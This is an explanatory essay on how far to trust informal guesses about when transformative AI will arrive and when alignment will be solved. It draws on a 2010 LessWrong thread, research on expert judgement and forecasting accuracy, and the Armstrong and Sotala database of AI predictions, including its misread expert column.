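# How far to trust informal guesses about when transformative AI will arrive and when alignment will be solved

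## The two dates people guess, and what a forecast of them contains

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as matching human workers at most jobs. Researchers, futurists and forum commenters have made such estimates since the field began in the 1950s, often naming a single year. Fewer people have guessed when someone will work out how to make a very capable AI act well by human values, a problem that writers in the 2000s called Friendliness and that is now called alignment. Most of these dates are informal guesses, in which a person names a year from personal impression without stating a method, definition or probability. How much weight they deserve depends first on what exactly the guesser claimed, and then on how accurate such guesses have been in the past.

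A December 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, contains a typical pair of guesses. In the replies to *Best career models for doing research?*, a post asking for career advice, one commenter put a "negative singularity", in which machines overtake humanity and everyone dies, at least 50 years away. When someone asked whether a positive singularity, if it happened at all, would come much later, the commenter said 75 years and added that this was becoming "very much total guesswork". The commenter also claimed to know that the negative singularity would not come within two decades, and thought one could bet on a few decades more.

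The questioner suspected that getting from a bad Singularity to a good one is much harder than getting a Singularity at all, and expected the time estimates to reflect that. The questioner also asked for an introduction to anyone willing to take the other side of the bet, at any odds, though whoever won that side would be dead. Counted from December 2010, the two decades end at the close of 2030, the 50 years in 2060 and the 75 years in 2085, so none of these dates has arrived yet.

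### Why the two dates come apart

The arrival of AI of a given power and a solution to Friendliness are separate events that depend on different work, and either could come first. A good Singularity of the kind the questioner had in mind needs both, and people must already know how to make the AI safe when they switch it on.

The 75-year figure covers only futures in which the solution comes in time, because if powerful AI comes first and kills everyone, no good Singularity can follow. These are mostly futures in which AI is slow to arrive. The 25-year gap between this figure and the 50-year figure for AI is therefore not the time researchers would need after AI arrives to make it Friendly.

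Some invented numbers show the effect. Let A be the number of years until powerful AI, equally likely to be 30, 60 or 90, and let F be the number of years until someone solves Friendliness, independent of A and equally likely to be 50, 80 or 110. The outcome is good when F is no larger than A, which happens in three of the nine equally likely combinations: A = 60 with F = 50, and A = 90 with F = 50 or F = 80. The good Singularity comes after (60 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 80 years on average. In the six bad combinations, AI arrives after 50 years on average. A forecaster with exactly these beliefs would report "50 years for a bad one, 80 for a good one", which is close to what the LessWrong commenter reported. The 30-year gap in this example is the difference between the average dates of good and bad outcomes, not time spent waiting for a theory after building an AI.

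In the good futures of this example, Friendliness is solved after 60 years on average, two decades before the good Singularity. So a conditional date like "75 years, if it happens" doesn't estimate when Friendliness will be solved. It also leaves out the probability that the condition holds, which is only one in three in the example.

Another reply in the thread questioned the example's assumptions. Whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, might change how people cooperate. A good outcome might then come by some unusual route, without anyone inventing AGI and then waiting for a theory of Friendliness. On that view, even requiring F to be no larger than A is too strict, and a date for the good outcome is even weaker evidence of a date for the theory.

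### What the milestones mean

In older forum writing, the Singularity is the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes very fast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil puts it in 2045. People stress different parts of the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, stressed that humans cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. Others mean an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so on. Smarter-than-human machines that could not speed up their own development would bring about the Singularity in Vinge's sense, but not yet an intelligence explosion.

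Friendly AI is a superintelligent AI that reliably acts well by human values. Alignment is the wider problem of making AI systems, present and future, pursue what their designers or humanity intend. People disagree about what would count as having "solved" it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the loosest of the terms. It suggests a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, but one writer means a system that could do 90% of office jobs and another means something that could affect the world as much as humanity has. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because firms take time to reorganise, someone can consistently expect machines capable of most office work in 2030 and the great economic upheaval in 2045, and could honestly give either year as "the date of AI".

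High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was meant to be a firmer term, but it also has more than one meaning. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Luke Muehlhauser started from their definition and tried to make it precise in his 2016 review of the evidence on timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. His HLMI can do 95% of the occupations on the United States government's list at least as well as the median person paid to do them, after six months of training or less, and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost.

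The last condition is lenient, since a machine that did a $30-an-hour job for $300,000 an hour would meet it, though no employer would buy it. Muehlhauser suggested that someone interested in jobs might instead ask when machines can replace median workers in 70% of occupations, with 12 months of training and at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in them at any price. A person could consistently give quite different years for these three definitions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has set a much higher bar in its surveys, defining HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is the relevant definition when HLMI appears in survey results, which vary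 greatly with the wording of the question.

The choice of threshold matters more because machines do not improve evenly. Muehlhauser pointed out that by the time an AI reaches human level at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. Two people who agree about every step of progress over the next 40 years might still name dates decades apart, because one means the year machines reach human level at most occupations and the other means the year they reach it at the last one.

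*Best career models for doing research?* contains a small example of the same problem. A commenter asked for the probability that "the fate of all 80 billion galaxies" (roughly, everything visible from Earth) would be decided on Earth within 100 years. One person answered about 10%, another 50%. The first later explained that they had taken the question to be about finishing a Friendly AI project within the century, so they had not counted dying of an engineered virus or a reckless AGI project that destroyed the world. The second mentioned no such exclusion, and in the ordinary sense of the words, an AI that killed everyone would decide the fate of the galaxies. We therefore can't tell from the two numbers whether they disagreed about AI a great deal or hardly at all.

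### What a bare date lacks

Even when the event is clearly defined, a guess of "75 years" has no probability attached. It could mean the year the guesser thinks most likely, the earliest year that seems plausible, or the median date, by which the guesser gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. A person who gives 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2047 has a median date of 2047. Similarly, if a forecaster's 10th percentile is 2030, they see a 10% chance that the event will have happened by then. Careful surveys ask for several of these points, commonly the years for 10%, 50% and 90%.

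The percentiles on either side of the median show how uncertain a forecaster is. If two forecasters both have a median of 2060, one might put the 10th and 90th percentiles at 2050 and 2070 while the other puts them at 2030 and 2150. Their forecasts look identical if they report only the median, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to have safeguards ready by 2030, because only the second forecaster considers that year a realistic possibility.

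Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of about 10 to 120 years, and called even that unstable. Counted from 2016, that is 2026 to 2136, with a 30% chance of a date outside the range. A contributor to Econlib (2016), an economics site, was even more reluctant to name a year, and said that nobody else had good knowledge of the date either. When pressed to infer a probability distribution from his own behaviour, he said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. That range is more informative than a single date, but he gave no percentage, so it could contain half of his probability or nearly all of it.

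Forecasts can also carry conditions, such as the "if it happens" in the LessWrong exchange. Müller and Bostrom told the AI scientists they surveyed to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Muehlhauser listed several things that could break that assumption or otherwise shift the date, including the collapse of society, an end to the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, and a decision not to go ahead because of safety concerns. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2050 assuming no disruption, and sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would delay the event past 2050, their forecast without the assumption should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. People who later quote such a forecast tend to give the year without the assumption.

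The lack of a stated method may be the worst gap, because without one nobody can find out where two forecasters disagree. According to Muehlhauser, virtually no HLMI forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the number in dispute, and the forecasts always seemed to rest partly on unexplained gut feeling. In conversation, when he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of the argument, such as how much past failures should count, their overall date rarely changed. He concluded that the estimate may never have depended on the parts under discussion, and said the same might be true of his own forecasts.

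By that standard, the person who said 10% in the LessWrong thread did rather well. They explained that Friendliness looks very hard, that mathematicians can take many decades to cross a comparable gap in understanding, and that brain emulations might speed up the work but are probably at least 80 years away. A reader who expected emulations in 30 years would know which step to dispute and in which direction the estimate should change.

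### How to judge a forecast

To be judged right or wrong later, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding the outcome. One example is "By the end of 2030 a machine will match the median paid worker in at least 95 of these 100 occupations." If the count is 94, the forecast is wrong, however impressive the machine is. "The Singularity will come in 75 years" has no such rule, so people could still disagree after 75 years about whether it had come.

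The usual way to score a forecast that has criteria and a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score penalizes confident errors heavily. If "I do know" that there will be no catastrophe by 2030 means a 1% chance of one, the forecaster scores 0.0001 if there is no catastrophe and about 0.98 if there is one.

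A single score shows little, since a bad forecaster can be lucky. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 should occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and the Singularity will happen at most once, so any evidence about a forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions.

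The base rate, finally, is how often or how fast comparable events have happened. Suppose researchers have solved about one in ten open problems of a certain kind each decade. The chance that a given problem of that kind will be solved within three decades is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The remark that comparable mathematical gaps take many decades is a base rate in rough form. To use it, a forecaster would have to say which gaps are comparable and how long each took, and disagreements usually start with the choice of comparison.

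### Why anyone wants the dates

People use these guesses to make plans. The person in Finland was choosing between an academic career and part-time freelance research, and one reply put tenure some 10 to 15 years after the start of graduate school. If powerful AI is 20 years away, most of that time would pass before an academic was free to choose problems, but if it is 75 years away, the delay hardly matters. Other commenters suggested earning a fortune first and funding a research institute later, a plan that also depends on how much time is left. One of them estimated the loss from delay by assuming that the Singularity was 100 years away and that the chance of a good one would fall linearly to zero over that time as the start of research was put off. Dividing 80 billion galaxies by the number of seconds in a century gave a loss of about 25 galaxies for every second of delay. One reader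 was awed by the figure, and another was surprised that nobody had asked where the numbers came from. The 100 years was an assumption, and assuming 50 instead doubles the loss.

When alignment researchers expect transformative AI to arrive affects what they choose to work on. A mathematical theory of how a safe superintelligence should reason might take decades, so it is worth starting only if that much time remains. Someone who expects powerful AI within ten years has more reason to study existing systems and look for partial protections that engineers can use soon. A guess that is too late leaves the theory half finished when transformative AI arrives, and one that is too early can lead people to abandon slow work that they had time to complete. Choosing well requires estimates of both dates, including the uncertainty in each, because the choice depends on how likely alignment is to be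 solved before transformative AI arrives.

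## What research on expert judgement says about such guesses

Anyone who accepts an estimate like "75 years" without a stated method is trusting the guesser's intuition. Psychologists long disagreed about when the intuitions of experienced people deserve that trust. Gary Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who could notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He stayed sure even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. Kahneman and Klein expected to argue when they worked together on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they found that they mostly agreed.

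### When experience produces skill

They describe skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and found that the nurses were responding to real signs of infection, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

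For this to work, the environment has to be regular enough that particular signs reliably go with particular outcomes. The person also needs a lot of practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. The outcomes don't have to be certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still gets better at spotting favourable bets. The second requirement depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

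People who lack one of these conditions still have intuitions, and these feel the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's chances to learn from it, rather than by the person's confidence.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor may be reliable about unpaid invoices and much less so about signs of fraud. Similarly, someone may be an expert in AI without being an expert at predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

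### How AI dates fare

Next-day weather forecasting meets both conditions well. Similar weather recurs often, and a meteorologist who gives a chance of rain every morning has a thousand scored forecasts in under three years. Meteorologists do worse with hail. Over longer periods even computer simulations fail, because tiny errors in the starting data grow large enough to spoil the forecast within weeks.

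People who guess when human-level AI will arrive get almost no practice, since someone who named 2060 in 2010 may wait half a century to learn how far off they were. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked AI dates against a list of task features drawn largely from Shanteau's work. Experts do better when tasks repeat, when they get feedback, when they agree about what they are looking at and when they can split the problem into parts. The only feature on the list that clearly favoured AI dates was that people expect some errors. Many forecasters simply reported a feeling. Armstrong and Sotala encouraged them to split the problem into parts or test themselves on nearer milestones.

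Practice at predicting nearer milestones is of limited help in predicting distant ones. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who become confident because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, then are just as confident about long-term judgements, where feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. An AI researcher could easily do the same. Years of seeing which experiments work should make someone good at guessing which will work next month, but that experience is little help in predicting what AI will be like in 2060.

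It is harder to say whether AI progress is regular enough to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala think this depends on whether AI needs mainly "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, or new insights. People can forecast grind reasonably well. The extreme case is computer chips, where the work of many engineers produced a fairly smooth trend of improvement. Insights are harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem.

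David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, guessed when three problems would be solved and got the order backwards. Muehlhauser retold the story in a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. In the early 1920s, Hilbert said something to the effect that everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years. Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

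He also had an advantage over anyone predicting when AI will arrive, because he could at least write down exactly what was missing. If AI needs new ideas, nobody can yet state them. A predicted date for solving Friendliness looks even less reliable if, as one of the LessWrong commenters thought, the problem resembles a large gap in mathematics. The arrival of AI might depend partly on steady work, such as building faster computers, but no similar work would obviously supply a missing theory.

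Experts also disagree widely. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI quotes, its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a self-improving AI would come within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Both knew a lot about computing. If that shared knowledge were enough to determine the date, their estimates should have been closer.

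### Errors that could shift a date

Even where people lack skill, their errors may follow a pattern. If predicted AI dates were always too early, for instance, a reader could correct them by assuming later dates. Psychologists have documented several such patterns in other kinds of estimate, though not all of them skew estimates in the same direction.

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students expected to need about 34 days and took about 56. Only three in ten finished by the date they had given. The students also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that average, 49 days, was too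 short. People did not show the same optimism when they estimated how long somebody else would take.

This should make dates too early when people are predicting their own work. It applies equally to AI researchers who predict their field's success and to alignment researchers who say when they will solve alignment. It gives little reason to think that an onlooker's date is too early. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, but they knew what a finished thesis looked like and had only weeks to go, so the same factor shouldn't be applied to a guess that transformative AI is 20 years away.

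Builders can also overestimate how long their work will take. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903. A person stuck on a hard problem may expect it to stay hard. The thesis experiment can't show how common that is, because everyone in it already knew how to do the task.

Another error is giving ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment that Slate Star Codex describes, people guessed how many numbers were in the Boston phone book by giving a range meant to have a 98% chance of being right. The true figure fell outside the range 40% of the time, instead of 2%. People were also overconfident on true-or-false questions. Those who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

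These errors were about trivia, and nobody has shown that the percentages hold for AI. High confidence can be justified when someone understands what determines the outcome, such as when they predict that a particular lottery ticket won't win. But the commenter who claimed to know that there would be no negative singularity for two decades had nothing like the rules of a lottery to rely on. Someone that sure should allow for being wrong much more often than they feel they will be.

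A range that is too narrow is overconfident, but not necessarily too early or too late. Widening it can still move the forecast mostly in one direction. If someone in 2026 gives a range of 2028 to 2034, the early end can move by at most two years, because transformative AI can't arrive in the past, while the late end could move by decades. Someone who expects AI very soon should therefore widen the range mainly by making the late end later.

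A number that people have just heard can also pull their estimates towards it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. This effect is called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65.

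Kahneman and Klein explain the anchoring effect with the average price of German cars. People who are first asked whether it is above or below $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, while people who are asked about $30,000 think of Volkswagens. Each group then averages the cars that came to mind, and their answers can differ by as much as half the gap between the starting figures, or $35,000 in this case. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them.

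Anchoring can make a guess about AI's arrival earlier or later, depending on which date the guesser heard first. If the half-the-gap figure applied to AI, people who had just read Kurzweil's 2045 and people who had just read 2100 would give dates up to 27 years apart, even if they knew the same things about AI. The LessWrong commenter's 75 years may also be anchored, since it came just after their own 50 and answered a question about how much later a good outcome would be, but the thread gives no way to check. If a whole community has the same famous date in mind, its members may also agree with one another because of that date rather than the evidence.

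### Forecasts that reach decades ahead

The evidence so far comes from short tasks, but guesses about AI usually concern dates decades away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of longer forecasts, which he published in 2005 after collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter on Tetlock's book of the same name. The experts rated three possible outcomes by dividing ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

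Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible", because the experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. They asked readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

That overstated the findings. As Tetlock and his co-authors later stressed, the 2005 study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and simple base rates on matters such as changes of leader, but not that they did no better than chance. It also provided almost no evidence about the distant future. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the study's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. Accuracy did fall towards chance over that time, but by less than the reviewer had assumed from others' descriptions of the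 study.

The reviewer looked for better evidence in old forecasting exercises but found little. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and many of their statements were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a program that does well on IQ tests or one that plays good chess.

Some of Tetlock's own questions did cover longer periods, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders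 would move or regions break away. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for the forecasters and for two mechanical rules, one that always gives the true base rate for the period and one that always predicts no change.

| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
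| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even at 25 years, everyone scored better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, though that is easy when most of the events never happen. Beating the base rate is harder, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known it, but both groups did so on both topics at 10 and 25 years. Specialist knowledge helped only on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists.

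One forecaster's notes from 1997 suggest where the advantage came from. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong forces held most of them back, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. So a forecast several years ahead can be right when the forecaster knows the particular cases and what drives them. But Tetlock and colleagues chose this example knowing how things had turned out.

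The researchers also acknowledged that the study could support only limited conclusions. There were four nuclear specialists in the first group and 11 in the second, and only three countries changed status. The researchers had deliberately chosen slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance. AI dates are harder to forecast because there are no other civilisations' attempts to build human-level AI to compare, whereas the nuclear specialists could compare countries, including some that had started weapons programmes and given them up.

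Among the same forecasters, most who began with a probability of 10% or more raised it for longer periods by less than a constant chance would require. For example, a 10% chance in each five-year period adds up to about 41% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters anchored on their first number. In an AI forecast, this error would make the date too late. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance in the next five years and only 20% in the next 25 needs a reason to think that the chance per period will fall.

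The forecasts of nuclear war are the most similar to forecasts of a Singularity, since a single event can overturn a good record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. Had one come before 2007, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). People who give transformative AI a low chance of arriving soon will likewise look like the better forecasters every year until it arrives, whether or not their probability was reasonable.

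### Why the dates may still carry information

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts much of this but draws a milder conclusion. It argues that experts have a poor reputation as forecasters because they fail at some kinds of prediction, though they do very well at others. Physicists predicted the existence of the Higgs boson, for example, and chemists can predict what a reaction will produce. How far to trust experts' predictions about AI depends on where AI falls between these successes and the failures. AI Impacts thought that predicting AI shared several features with the harder cases, but had not looked closely at how much those features matter.

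Because the forecasters disagree, many of them must be wrong, often by decades. But a set of dates spread over a century may still show roughly where the probability lies, even if no single date deserves much trust. The nuclear and border forecasts give this some support, because the averaged forecasts were more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. Averaging helped most at 25 years, where Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people disagreed mainly because of random error. It can't remove an error that everybody shares, such as one caused by a common anchor.

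AI Impacts thought the only plausible large errors shared across AI predictions were ones that make the dates too early. People who expect quick progress are more likely to become AI experts, which it thought might shift the median by around two decades. Predictions of early arrival are also more likely to be published, which it thought would add less than another decade to the error. Overall, it guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but "still potentially fairly informative". This fits the evidence better than the view that such forecasts are impossible.

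In his MIRI article, Muehlhauser used the same mixture of doubt and information to set limits on how confident anyone should be. He thought it unreasonable in 2013 to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away. These limits still allow a median anywhere from 30 to 100 years away, and he admitted that he had not explained his reasoning for them in detail.

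The people in these psychology studies made judgements about sick babies, phone books, theses and borders. The results give good reason to expect that a bare date for transformative AI, or for a solution to alignment, will be a poor forecast. They don't show whether the typical error is 10 years or 60, because none of the studies compared a predicted date for AI with what happened.

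## What collections of public predictions show

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala studied public predictions about AI using a database that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had paid for. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions, including philosophical claims such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Ninety-five of the predictions implied a date for human-level AI. Because these 95 are all about when AI will arrive, they can't show how well anyone predicts when alignment will be solved.

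### How a statement became a date

Very few of the 95 predictions named a year with a 50% chance attached, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called its median estimate. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the middle opinion if a source reported several experts' views. Some people had predicted AI slightly below human level and others AI far above it, but he left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of each. For phrases like "within thirty years", he judged from the context whether the speaker meant a range or an end date.

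AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives an example of how much these rules can matter. People who say AI will come "in about 100 years" or "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the rules could put their predictions 50 years apart. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong encouraged readers to work out their own medians from the original statements. He also noted that the list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he said he no longer stood by.

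The dates turned out to be very spread out. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven people expected AI after 2100.

The predicted dates also clustered 16 to 25 years after the person made the prediction, with 34 of the 95 (36%) in that range. In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post about the same data, Armstrong (2012) also noticed a slight rise at 50 years, the distance the LessWrong commenter chose for a negative singularity. Twelve predictions were more than 75 years out.

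A popular explanation for the bunching is that a date about 20 years away suits the forecaster, who gets credit for working on something that will soon matter and will have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. The data can't show whether people think this way. Some of the bunching could also come from Armstrong's rules, because "within 40 years" becomes 20 years, the midpoint, if the reader treats it as a range.

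### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Another explanation is that people hope AI will save them from death, and so predict that it will come just in time. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) named this idea after MIT researcher Pattie Maes and writer Joel Garreau. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. His "law" was that most favourable predictions about future technology fall by that date. He admitted he hadn't checked many predictions to confirm it.

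The original evidence was a small survey by Maes. She looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched for every person. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this account to Kelly, who got it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

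Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the person would live. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the person's expected death. AI Impacts later compared people's ages with how far away they thought AI was. If people tended to choose dates near their own deaths, older people would predict much shorter waits, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

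This is good evidence that hope of personal survival didn't strongly shape these dates for human-level AI. It is weaker evidence about predictions of the Singularity or of copying minds into computers because, as AI Impacts points out, those events might save a person from death fairly directly, while a machine that can do human work might not. Kelly's wording is also looser than the version Armstrong and Sotala tested. It includes dates decades before the predictor's death, so a 25-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years satisfies Kelly's law whether or not they have thought about dying.

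### The misread column

The 2012 paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others, and graphs of the two groups had nearly the same shape.

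Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. She found no column in the published data that separated experts from non-experts. One set of columns recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, and 33 did not. Sotala thought someone must have read this column as a list of experts, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

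The expert label seems to have covered predictions in which an expert gave an intuition without further reasons or a non-expert relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer speeds therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine, was in the expert group, but the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others were in both groups because they made several predictions and did not justify them all in the same way.

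Grace found obviously doubtful labels on about ten of the 95 predictions, but thought the "expert authority" label was fairly closely related to real expertise. Still, the groups were too mixed to show whether experts differ from other people. Predictions with the label resembled those without it. Grace didn't find this surprising, since whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion may be close to random.

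Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh again judged experts to be unreliable about AI dates in a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which appeared before anyone corrected the mistake. The wide disagreement in the data still supports that judgement, but the comparison with non-experts doesn't. The correction doesn't show that experts are more accurate than non-experts either, because testing that would require comparing their predicted dates with the actual arrival of human-level AI.

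### How the groups differ

AI Impacts had already been cleaning up the database by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. It also added some predictions that the original search had missed. The cleaned database had 65 predictions, and their middle date, based on Armstrong's median estimates, was 2030, the same as before.

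AI Impacts also recorded the year by which each statement implied that AI would more likely than not exist. If someone said only that AI would exist by 2050, it recorded 2050. The median on this measure was 2037. Some of these people may have expected AI sooner than the recorded year, because the year they mentioned depends on what they were talking about. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 will also agree that it will exist by 2060, and a database might contain only the second statement.

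To replace the faulty comparison, Armstrong calculated new percentages for four groups: AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. The table shows them beside the median dates AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI over 75 years away | Middle date, since 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
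| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 | 41 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He gave no group sizes, but his percentages match 13 predictions by AGI researchers, 22 by other AI researchers, 15 by futurists and 8 by others. If those sizes are right, the 13% in the last group is one prediction out of eight, and two would have been 25%.

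He still thought that every group except the last favored predictions of 10 to 25 years. But the tendency looks weaker than it did in 2012, because the new range contains the same share of predictions as the old one, 36%, while covering 15 years instead of ten. Among AI researchers outside AGI, nearly as many put AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away.

The clearest difference is between AGI researchers and AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The two groups' median dates were 18 years apart, so the "expert" date for AI depends a lot on how many people from each group a collection includes. Even this comparison is rough, because one of her colleagues sorted people into the groups quickly, using what he knew of them and some web searches,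 and he probably already knew some of their dates.

Grace considered three explanations for why AGI researchers predict earlier dates than other researchers. They may underestimate how long their own project will take, as students do with their theses. They may know something that other researchers haven't learned yet. Or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to choose to work on it. Only the second would be a reason to trust AGI researchers more than others. Grace looked for signs of each in the distribution of dates, but all three would produce similar graphs, and all roughly fitted the data.

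### Whose dates end up in a collection

The third explanation could make experts' dates too early even if none of them reasons badly. Suppose five equally well-informed people expect AI in 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 years. Their median is 60 years. If the three who expect AI soonest become AI researchers, the median within the field is 40 years. If the two who expect it soonest then specialise in AGI, the median among AGI researchers is 30 years. Nobody has changed their mind, but a survey of only the AGI researchers would give a median half as far away as the whole group's.

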